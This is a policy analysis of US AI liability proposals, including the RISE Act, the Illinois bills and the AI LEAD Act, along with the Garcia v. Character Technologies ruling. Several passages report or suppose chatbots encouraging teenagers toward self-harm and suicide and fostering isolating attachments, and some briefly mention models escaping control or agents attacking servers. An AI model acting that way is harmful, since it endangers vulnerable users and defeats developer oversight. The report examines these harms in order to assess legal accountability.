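Ball's draft also offers developers a bargain, but with different terms. They would take on disclosure duties, which Ball considers a modest burden in exchange for a three-year bar on states passing or enforcing certain new kinds of rules for AI developers. Injured people would keep their right to sue.

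### What immunity would buy in 2026

Some companies already publish the kind of document that the RISE Act would reward with protection from liability. OpenAI has a long public specification, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on a public constitution. According to Chan, they were the only two developers to have published such documents, though he says an older set of rules from Google DeepMind might count.

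Companies disclose system prompts less consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published theirs while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed these prompts closely, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. He and the institute evidently disagree about xAI, which posts its prompts in an online code repository. Willison also found that Anthropic's public version left out the descriptions of the tools the model could use.

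The immunity would mostly reward Anthropic for what it already does, although the company would have to add its rater instructions and any missing parts of its prompts. OpenAI would also have to reveal its system prompts. The public would learn most from Google and Meta if they accepted the offer. Whether they would is hard to know, since neither has said what it thinks immunity from professional clients' lawsuits is worth. The RISE Act would at least give all of these companies a financial reason to keep publishing, which any of them could now stop doing.

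European rules have also made the documents easier to produce. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories describe the principles their models should follow, how the models should rank conflicting instructions, which topics they should refuse, and their system prompts. Signatories send these descriptions to the EU's AI Office so that it can judge whether their safety measures fit the risks. Chan argues that a signatory must include the prompts for each of its own products that uses the model. The code doesn't make the descriptions public, but a company that has already written one for the AI Office could publish it with little extra work.

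California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile mandated a different kind of disclosure, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one template, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The frameworks directly address catastrophic risks. In Illinois, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), they must explain how a company manages the risk that its model will contribute to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks on its own or escaping its developer's control.

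Illinois has also partly answered the complaint about audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, in July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual independent audit as its main advance on the other two states. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced. The Illinois audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These penalties are small for companies of this size, though a published finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules might hurt it more.

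None of these states gave developers immunity in exchange. That weakens the case for the RISE Act's bargain, because legislatures can get safety disclosures from the largest companies without giving up anyone's right to sue. Parts of the industry now accept this. Anthropic has proposed legislation that would require companies to publish a safety framework, and a summary document whenever they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability. The state laws still don't do quite what Kokotajlo and Ball wanted, because they require a safety framework, which describes how a company looks for dangers, rather than a specification, which describes what the company wants the model to do. A company with an excellent testing program could still train a model to obey one man.

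### Immunity for catastrophes

The RISE Act would give developers conditional protection from lawsuits over professional errors. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would offer a similar kind of conditional protection for catastrophes.

Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train or whose computing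 cost exceeded $100 million.

In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents. It could skip them for a model it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

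Strangely, the bill would have begun protecting developers at the point where damages became large enough to influence their decisions about safety. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. If the attack killed or seriously injured 60 people, their families could sue for negligence under ordinary law, but if it killed 200, the developer would be immune.

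Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, but this bill would make victims prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, whose defense of liability appeared earlier, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

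OpenAI then changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published parts of the company's written testimony from May 2026, in which Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that the company had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety and had said nothing about the safe harbor. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was the core of the bill and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the company later endorsed SB 315, which includes audits and does not grant immunity. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, after its last committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

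OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published on June 2, 2026, doesn't offer the same bargain. It asks Congress to require safety frameworks, transparency reports and annual audits. Its one sentence on liability states the principle that companies should remain answerable for severe harms and that the law should offer them no "blanket safe harbors". Khan (2026) calls that sentence "a stance rather than a standard" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which reproduces the plan with comments on each provision.

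Ruling out "blanket" immunity still allows narrower immunity. Lummis also denied that her bill gave AI "blanket immunity", yet it contains a safe harbor. Khan points out that Congress would still have to decide who could sue, what standard of care would apply, and whether compliance with the federal rules would protect a company completely or only count as evidence that it had been careful. With complete protection, a developer that had passed its audits could not be sued over a pandemic that its model helped start. If compliance were only evidence, the victims' families could still try to persuade a jury that the audits had missed something a careful company would have caught.

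## The AI LEAD Act: a federal right to sue over defective AI

The RISE Act would not affect a teenager who talks to a chatbot in his bedroom, because no learned professional is involved. Senators Durbin and Hawley wrote the AI LEAD Act with such cases in mind. Durbin previewed the bill on September 16, 2025, at a Senate hearing where three parents described what had happened to their children. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, a mother who testified as Jane Doe said that Character.AI's app, in which users chat with AI characters, appeared in Apple's store as "fun and safe" with an age rating of 12 and over. She said that within months of downloading it, her son became paranoid and withdrawn and began to harm himself.

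A simplified version of such a case shows how the bill would work. A 15-year-old boy downloads a companion app with the same advertising. For three months he spends his nights talking to a character that acts as his girlfriend. When he writes about hurting himself, the character encourages him to do it and tells him his parents wouldn't understand. He stops eating, injures himself and spends a month in the hospital. His parents find the conversations on his phone and hire a lawyer.

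### What counts as AI and as harm

The lawyer must first show that the app is an AI system, which is easy. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers any software that can make or help make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given objective, whether it uses machine learning, statistics or "other algorithmic or computational methods". That last phrase describes nearly all software, so a spreadsheet that forecasts sales would qualify, as would a thermostat that decides when to turn on the heating. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says the definition also covers AI components inside larger products, such as a car's automatic braking.

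Five months before the bill appeared, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) warned a House committee that broad definitions of AI cover spreadsheet analysis and routine marketing software that can do little harm. That objection is stronger against licensing than against liability, because under the AI LEAD Act the maker of a spreadsheet program has no forms to file and pays nothing unless the program injures somebody. Still, a bug in an accounting program could lead to a federal lawsuit, which the sponsors probably didn't intend.

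The bill declares every AI system a product, so the boy's lawyer would not have to argue that it is one, as she would under current law. One federal judge, however, has already treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

A plaintiff must also show harm. Property damage, physical injury, illness and death count, as they do in ordinary product cases. The bill adds financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, and any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Relatives can claim for their own resulting losses, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship.

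These additions are more generous to plaintiffs than the model act the bill draws on. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson traces part of the text to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. ALEC's *Product Liability Act* allows no recovery for emotional harm without a related physical injury, and it leaves commercial losses to contract law. The AI LEAD Act drops both limits. The boy could sue over his distress even if he had never injured himself, and a man who never used a chatbot could sue over harm to his reputation if it falsely described him as an embezzler.

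Distortion of behavior is the vaguest kind of harm on the list. The Drug and Device Law Blog, written by defense lawyers, asks what it is and how anyone would prove it. The boy's case is a good example, since he stopped eating and turned against his parents. A harder case would be a girl who suffers no injury but talks to her AI companion for four hours every evening. One jury might find that highly offensive, while another might consider it normal for a teenager.

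### Careless design

The bill gives the boy four possible ways to win damages from the developer, and he needs to succeed on only one. For each, he must prove his case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not.

The first route is negligent design. The boy must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a proximate cause of his injury.

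The AI LEAD Act defines "design" unusually broadly. ALEC's version covers a product's intended or known characteristics and the usual result of the manufacturing process. The AI LEAD Act adds the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behavior), testing, auditing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Even if nobody at the company told the character to encourage self-harm, the model may have learned to do so from online fiction or from training that rewarded it for keeping users in the conversation. The company could not escape liability by arguing that it never designed that behavior.

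This doesn't make the developer liable for every unexpected behavior, because the claimant must still show that the risk was foreseeable. The bill doesn't specify how specific the foreseeable risk must be. Developers know that large models sometimes misbehave, and if that general knowledge were enough, almost any harm would be foreseeable. If the claimant had to show that the particular failure was foreseeable, new kinds of failure would rarely lead to liability. The boy's case doesn't depend on the answer, since any maker of a companion app for teenagers should expect that some users will talk about hurting themselves.

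The plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design that the developer could have used when it sold or distributed the product, and prove that not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". The bill's wording is almost identical to the American Law Institute's 1998 recommendation.

A lawyer suing over a companion app can find alternative designs in the industry's announcements. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, on the day of the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced plans to predict which users were under 18 and send them to a different version of ChatGPT, to let parents set hours when their children couldn't use it, and to restrict conversations about suicide and self-harm. If one company can do this, another probably can too. But the announcement would be weaker evidence about an app from 2023, because the developer could reply that nobody could reliably predict a user's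 age then.

Whether an alternative was reasonable depends largely on its costs and benefits. *Operational Agency* (2026) connects this test to Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. For AI, B would include the cost of content filters or human oversight.

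Suppose a self-harm filter would cost the companion app $2 million a year, including lost revenue from users who leave because it annoys them. The app has a million teenage users. Without the filter, each has a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of an injury that costs $1 million on average, so the app can expect five injuries and $5 million in losses a year. If the filter would prevent 60% of those injuries, it would save $3 million, and the developer was careless to leave it out. If teenagers can get around the filter so easily that it would prevent only 20%, it would save $1 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it. The developer might still be liable for not building a better filter. *Operational Agency* treats "brittle" safeguards as an unreasonable choice when sturdier ones were feasible.

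ALEC's act requires the alternative design to be practical and not to significantly impair the product's usefulness. The AI LEAD Act omits those words, so a developer would have to argue that an impractical or much less useful alternative is not "reasonable". For example, the developer could argue that a companion app that ends every dark conversation would be worse for lonely teenagers with nobody else to talk to. That argument is serious, but it would be a weak defense for an app that encouraged self-harm.

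The date of distribution could also cause trouble because a company can change a chatbot every week after releasing it, unlike a toy car. If the boy downloaded the app in January and an update in March made the character more possessive, the developer could argue that the app was safe when it was distributed. According to National Law Review, courts may not easily identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that learns. The sensible solution is to treat each update as a new distribution, but the bill doesn't include that rule.

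### Shortcuts for proving a defect

The bill relaxes these requirements in three situations.

A claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson point out that the bill doesn't define this phrase. The traditional example is a toy gun that shoots pellets hard enough to injure children, because it is so dangerous and has so little use. A companion app that offered romance to 12-year-olds might be another. The boy's lawyer would probably make this argument only as a fallback, since safer companion apps are clearly possible.

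The second shortcut lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something else. This could help plaintiffs a great deal in AI cases, because even the developer may be unable to find what in a neural network produced a particular sentence.

The wording comes from the same 1998 guidance, and a federal appeals court recently applied it strictly in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026). A woman said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off for no reason and made her crash. Her experts couldn't identify a defect, so she asked the court to infer one. The court refused because the car still existed and she had never carried out the further inspection her own expert recommended. It added that the car was 14 years old, had gone more than 93,000 miles and had been through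 several accidents and repairs, any of which might explain the fault.

The ruling predicted the law of the Virgin Islands and wouldn't bind a court applying the AI LEAD Act, but judges would probably consult it because the words are the same. A developer that had kept the version of the model the boy used could then insist that his experts test it. If the developer had deleted that version, the boy would have a better claim to the inference. He would also have an advantage over the driver, because a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers never leaves the developer's control. Courts are cautious partly because many people may handle a product after it leaves the manufacturer.

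The Drug and Device Law Blog considers this part of the bill too loose. It argues that a model's output varies so much with the prompt and the safeguards that no result is "ordinary", and that states usually make plaintiffs rule out other reasonable causes. The first point is fair, but the second seems overstated, because Porter found that the same wording will often require a plaintiff to discount other causes in practice. The boy's lawyer should therefore expect questions about bullying, earlier depression and trouble at home.

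The third shortcut treats a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. The Congressional Research Service reports that several states require companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. If the boy lives in one of those states and the app had no such procedure, he wouldn't have to argue that the design was defective, but he would still have to prove that a proper procedure would have prevented his injury.

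Compliance helps the developer much less than a violation hurts it. A court may consider compliance as evidence, but a developer that followed every rule can still lose. The Drug and Device Law Blog calls this biased and notes that the European Union's new product liability directive merely presumes a defect after a violation, so the company can try to rebut it. The imbalance is defensible, though, because safety rules are often minimum standards that legislators wrote before a product existed, and the developer knows much more about the product's dangers than they did.

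### Inadequate warnings

On the second route, the boy must prove that the developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings and that this failure was a proximate cause of his injury. The developer is liable only if it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Complaints from other parents and internal tests in which the character encouraged self-harm would both be strong evidence.

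A warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and if it tells an ordinary user enough about the risks and safe use. For this app, the ordinary user might well be a teenager. A paragraph on page 30 of the terms of service wouldn't be enough. A notice at sign-up that the character may respond badly to talk of self-harm would be better, but it is unlikely to deter a boy who thinks he is in love.

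The stronger argument is that a warning would have reached his parents. Jane Doe testified that her family already used parental controls and screen time limits, and that her son had no social media accounts. Parents that careful might well have refused the app if its store page had described the danger.

Developers don't have to warn about risks that are open and obvious, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. National Law Review tells companies that this defense is "unavailable" for minors, though a developer could presumably try to rebut the presumption. It might succeed if the user were a 17-year-old who had written a school essay on the dangers of companion apps.

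The bill assesses the developer's knowledge as of the time the product "left the developer's control". A hosted chatbot never leaves the developer's control, so a court could find that the developer must keep adding warnings as it learns of new dangers. The court could instead decide that control passes with each download, in which case a developer that discovered a danger the next day might owe no further warning under this section.

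### Broken promises

Under the third route, the boy must show that the developer made an express warranty about the app, that the app didn't match it, and that this failure was a proximate cause of his harm. He doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. An express warranty is any material, positive statement, promise or description relating to the product.

"Fun" is an opinion, and no court would award damages over it. "Safe" is more definite, especially next to an age rating of 12 and over, but the developer would call it ordinary sales talk. ALEC's model act supports that defense by excluding general praise, and requires that the claimant, or someone acting for him, relied on the statement. The AI LEAD Act has neither limit, so the boy could win on this ground even if nobody in his family had read the store page before he downloaded the app.

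The definition might be broad enough to include a model specification. If a company publishes a specification saying that its model never encourages self-harm, a lawyer could argue that this describes the product, and the company would answer that it describes a goal. If courts sided with the lawyer, the AI LEAD Act would make companies liable for inaccuracies in the same documents that the RISE Act rewards them for publishing. A cautious company might then publish less.

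### Strict liability

On the fourth route, the boy must prove that the app was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer distributed it, and that the defect was a proximate cause of his harm. It is no defense that the developer took all possible care or that the boy never bought anything from it. Misuse is no defense either if it was reasonably foreseeable, as a teenager lying about his age to open an account clearly is.

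Most of this language dates from 1965, when the American Law Institute first endorsed strict liability for products. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school textbook, prints the 1965 and 1998 rules together. The AI LEAD Act combines them, using the 1998 test for careless design and the 1965 wording for strict liability. A cross-reference limits the requirement of a reasonable alternative design to the first route. Read literally, the fourth route requires neither carelessness nor a safer design, so a claimant would have little reason to use the first.

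The bill also does not define a defective condition. Courts normally separate manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle, from design defects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the shift toward negligence has affected claims about designs and warnings, while liability for manufacturing defects remains truly strict. The Drug and Device Law Blog notes that the AI LEAD Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects and puts every kind of strict liability into one category.

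In a Texas case described in CALI's chapter, a jury awarded $215,380 to a man whose new Ford pickup had come apart, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial. The trial judge had defined a defect as an unreasonably dangerous "condition" without requiring jurors to find that the truck departed from its intended design. The higher court feared that jurors would guess at what went wrong. A federal jury under the AI LEAD Act could face a similar question about what went wrong in a language model, which is much harder to inspect than a truck.

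Under the Texas instruction, a product was unreasonably dangerous if it was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The boy would have a strong case under that standard, because no family expects an app rated for ages 12 and over to encourage a child to hurt himself.

The ambiguity matters most to careful developers. Suppose the company had installed the best available filter, tested the app on thousands of simulated conversations with troubled teenagers, and warned parents clearly, but the character still encouraged the boy after a strange series of messages that no tester had thought of. He would lose on the first two routes. On a literal reading of the fourth he could still win, and the company would pay for an accident it couldn't reasonably have prevented. He would probably lose if judges applied the alternative design test, as most states do for design claims, and Congress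 could settle whether it applies by adding one sentence to the bill.

### When the deployer pays

As under the RISE Act, one product can have several developers. If a startup built the companion app on a larger company's language model, the boy could sue both.

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. Read literally, that includes the boy, but a more typical deployer would be a youth club that licenses the finished app and offers it to its members. The club isn't liable merely for using the app, but it becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the app, or if it intentionally misuses the app contrary to its intended purpose and causes harm.

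A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function or design. Secretly disabling the self-harm filter would probably qualify, but the club could add a stricter filter because the bill exempts changes that only reduce risk. The developer escapes strict liability only for harm that the modification alone caused. If the character was already prone to encouraging self-harm and the missing filter made this worse, both the developer and the club could be liable.

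The deployer can also be liable for the developer's mistakes. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach, the court may hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed. The club could then have to pay for a flaw it knew nothing about. It may seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal costs, but it is unlikely to recover much if the developer is bankrupt. If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that asks to leave, unless the deployer is liable for its own conduct.

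This rule gives schools and hospitals a good reason to avoid developers too poor to pay a court judgment, or to insist that they carry insurance. It may also deter small organizations from using startups' AI products, including good ones.

One provision on shared fault contradicts itself by making the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm each one caused. Joint and several liability normally means that the victim can collect the full amount from either party, while liability for a portion means that each pays only its share. If the developer owed 80% and could pay only part of it, the judge's reading of the provision might determine whether the boy could collect the rest from the deployer.

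### Getting into court

Jane Doe told senators that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. The company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100. The AI LEAD Act would make such terms unenforceable. Developers and deployers could not use terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The ban would also apply to contracts between developers and deployers.

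The $100 limit would clearly be void. It is less certain that the arbitration clause would be, because the bill doesn't mention arbitration and the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. The family has the better argument, since a clause that keeps them out of court rules out a forum, but Congress could prevent years of litigation by mentioning arbitration explicitly.

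The bill lets victims, their legal representatives and attorneys general sue in federal court. It doesn't give companies that right, even though it defines a "claimant" as any person, including corporations, and the heading of its main section refers to "harm to business or consumer". A shop that lost money because of a faulty pricing program might therefore have suffered harm under the bill but be unable to sue over it. A sole owner would have a better chance of being allowed to sue than a corporation.

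A court could award damages, restitution and reasonable legal fees. Fee awards matter to a family whose losses are small compared with the cost of experts on language models. The court could also issue an injunction, for example ordering the developer to block minors from romantic role play. Even for an injunction, a claimant would have to prove harm, because all four routes to liability require it. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount for them.

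Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years don't start until they turn 18, so the boy could sue until he was 22. His parents would have only four years to sue for their own losses. ALEC pairs its model act with a separate ten-year rule that generally protects older products, but the AI LEAD Act has no final cutoff. A developer could be sued over a model it withdrew 15 years earlier if the victim had only just learned what caused the harm.

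### Foreign developers and past injuries

If a foreign company made the companion app, the family's lawyer might struggle to deliver the legal papers. The bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to accept such papers before they make a product available there. The Attorney General would keep a public registry of these agents and could ask a court to block products from developers that hadn't named one. This requirement is the closest the bill comes to licensing, but it involves no review of the product's safety. It also doesn't guarantee payment, because a company with an agent may have no money or property in the country. The family might then have to pursue a deployer.

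The act would apply to any lawsuit filed on or after the day it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Families like those at the 2025 hearing could therefore use it if they were still within the time limit. National Law Review expects objections about fairness and due process, since companies would owe damages under rules that didn't exist when they released their products. The design and warning tests reduce this problem a little because they are based on the risks and alternatives of the time. But the act also covers new kinds of harm, and a company that released a chatbot in 2023 had no reason to expect a federal claim for distorting someone's behavior. Applying the act to old injuries can't deter conduct that has already happened, so the case for doing it depends entirely on compensating the victims.

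## Who backed and opposed the AI LEAD Act, and why

Twelve organizations endorsed the AI LEAD Act when Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. About half of them campaign for children or represent families in court. Less than two weeks before the bill's introduction, three parents had testified to the Senate about chatbots.

### The parents' hearing

Hawley chaired the September 16 hearing of a Judiciary subcommittee. Jane Doe's son had survived his time on Character.AI, but the other two parents had each lost a son.

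Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16, and the family sued OpenAI three weeks before the hearing. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation recounts in *A.I. LEAD Act* that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT answered that this didn't mean he owed them survival.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". By then she had been suing the company for almost a year, and a judge had let most of her case go ahead.

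The parents complained about particular messages and also about how the companies had designed their products, which is the kind of complaint product liability law deals with. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group whose clients testified, described chatbots "designed to mimic humans in misleading ways" that lacked basic safety features and any means of intervening in a mental health crisis.

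### The case for the bill

Meetali Jain, who founded the Tech Justice Law Project, argued that strong product liability law makes companies think about safety throughout development, "not only when products fail". Suppose the maker of a companion app can launch in May, or spend another month building a self-harm filter and launch in June. If nobody can sue, the company loses a month's revenue by waiting and pays nothing for the injuries the filter would have prevented. With liability, it has to weigh the lost revenue against the damages it might owe.

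There is some evidence for this. OpenAI, which the Raines were already suing, announced parental controls and age prediction on the day of the hearing. In August 2026 it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of bad publicity. The new protections may also be inadequate, since the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some don't work as intended.

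Bria AI was the only AI company among the endorsers. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement that the bill's greatest value lay in "moving beyond punishment after the fact" to clear standards for development. But the bill doesn't list any tests or safeguards that developers must use. Judges and juries would set the standards case by case, so the first companies to lose in court would learn what the law required only after someone had been hurt.

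Other supporters cared most about getting victims into court. Linda Lipsen, who runs the American Association for Justice, the main trial lawyers' association, said the bill would let people hurt by AI seek justice "in front of a judge and jury". The Social Media Victims Law Center also endorsed the bill and called unregulated AI a "clear and present danger to American kids". The law center and the association's members would earn fees from these cases, but a right to sue does little for a family that can't find a lawyer willing to take the case.

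The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes manipulative technology, was not a listed endorser but praised the bill separately. Its *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that consumers have "no clear path to accountability" when AI harms them. That was a fair description in 2025. A family could sue, but it first had to persuade a judge that a chatbot was a product, and the company might try to force the case into arbitration, as Character.AI did with Jane Doe. The center was also concerned about harms beyond those to children, including bad medical, legal and financial advice, automated decisions that cost people money, and malfunctions that disrupt businesses.

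A third argument came from the history of social media. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an AI safety group, called it a "critical mistake" that had shielded social media companies "from all accountability", and said the same companies now build advanced AI. Issue One, a political reform group, also cited Section 230, and Fairplay, which campaigns for children, warned against repeating the mistakes of social media.

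"All accountability" is too strong, since Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. But the settlement came more than twenty years after Facebook started, and Billen's point is the delay. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because Section 230 concerns words written by others, while a chatbot produces its own. In Garcia's case, the companies relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that their app wasn't a product.

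Billen said the bill would extend to AI "the same standards that already apply to cars, toys, or pharmaceuticals". The Transparency Coalition, which works on AI legislation, similarly cited 120 years of law covering everything from car brakes to aspirin. These comparisons make it hard to justify exempting AI from product liability. But new drugs also need federal approval and new cars have to meet federal safety standards, so the comparisons support more regulation than the AI LEAD Act, which would allow lawsuits over AI products without requiring approval.

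### What the endorsers left out

In the Senate announcement, no endorser mentioned mass casualties, AI-assisted weapons or humans losing control of an AI system. Issue One came closest, saying that liability helps make products safe for "our national security, and our democracy" as well as for children. NCOSE used the word "catastrophic", but to describe the consequences of banning AI regulation.

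Encode's silence on catastrophic risks is the most surprising, because the group works on them. Encode takes credit for a provision in the 2025 defense authorization act that made it US policy that AI must never compromise nuclear safeguards, and that only positive human action by the president can launch a nuclear weapon. It also secured language in a Senate report urging the Pentagon's research agency to prioritize reliable and interpretable AI. But its case for the AI LEAD Act was about social media and ordinary consumer products.

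The list also lacks the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the AI Futures Project, which focus mainly on the most extreme dangers of AI. Their absence doesn't mean they opposed the bill. The Future of Life Institute works with this coalition. In May 2026 it signed a letter against federal preemption of state AI laws, published by Tech Oversight (2026), alongside Fairplay, NCOSE, Parents RISE! and the Transparency Coalition, and it has drafted stricter liability bills of its own. The AI Futures Project had tentatively endorsed the RISE Act three months before the AI LEAD Act appeared. The RISE Act therefore had clearer support from people worried about superintelligence, even though it would have barred some victims' lawsuits, because it would have made model specifications public.

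At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The AI LEAD Act already covers software agents, but it doesn't clearly let corporations sue, and they are usually the victims when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

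### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's lawsuit was the first major test of whether a chatbot could be a product. According to her complaint, Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and quit his junior varsity basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 Sewell fatally injured himself moments after his last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October.

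In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the companies asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether those facts would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on May 21, 2025.

The companies had argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's strict liability rule applies to products but doesn't define the term, and its standard examples are objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. When a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, a court rejected her product claim because the harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a driver hit someone, allegedly because the app distracted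 him. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

Conway applied the same distinction, holding that Character.AI's app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore complain that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

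That distinction is difficult to apply to a language model. When a character encourages a boy to hurt himself, the message is expression, but it also results from how the company trained the model. Under Conway's ruling, a family that can point to a missing age check has a claim, but one whose only complaint is what the chatbot wrote might not. The AI LEAD Act would help the second family because it treats the whole system, including its training, as a product.

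Conway also found that, if Garcia's allegations were true, the companies owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. She kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and specialized computing power to Character.AI, and that Google employees had studied the dangers of an earlier model on which the app was based. If that was true, Google could be liable both as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly helping Character.AI. Many AI products run on a model from a larger company, which is usually the one with the money to pay damages.

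The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The decision encouraged other families, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists three more suits against Character.AI, two in Colorado and one in New York, all filed on the day of the Senate hearing or the day before.

But no jury heard Garcia's case. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Clare Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good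 cause.

Conway's ruling is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests. One federal judge was willing to treat part of a chatbot as a product under Florida law. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, no appeals court reviewed it, and nobody had to prove that the app caused Sewell's death. A family suing in Ohio could cite it, but the company could still argue that its chatbot was a service.

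Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlement. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and is looking for a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone with an unpaid claim against it may now have to compete with its other creditors.

### The states sue OpenAI

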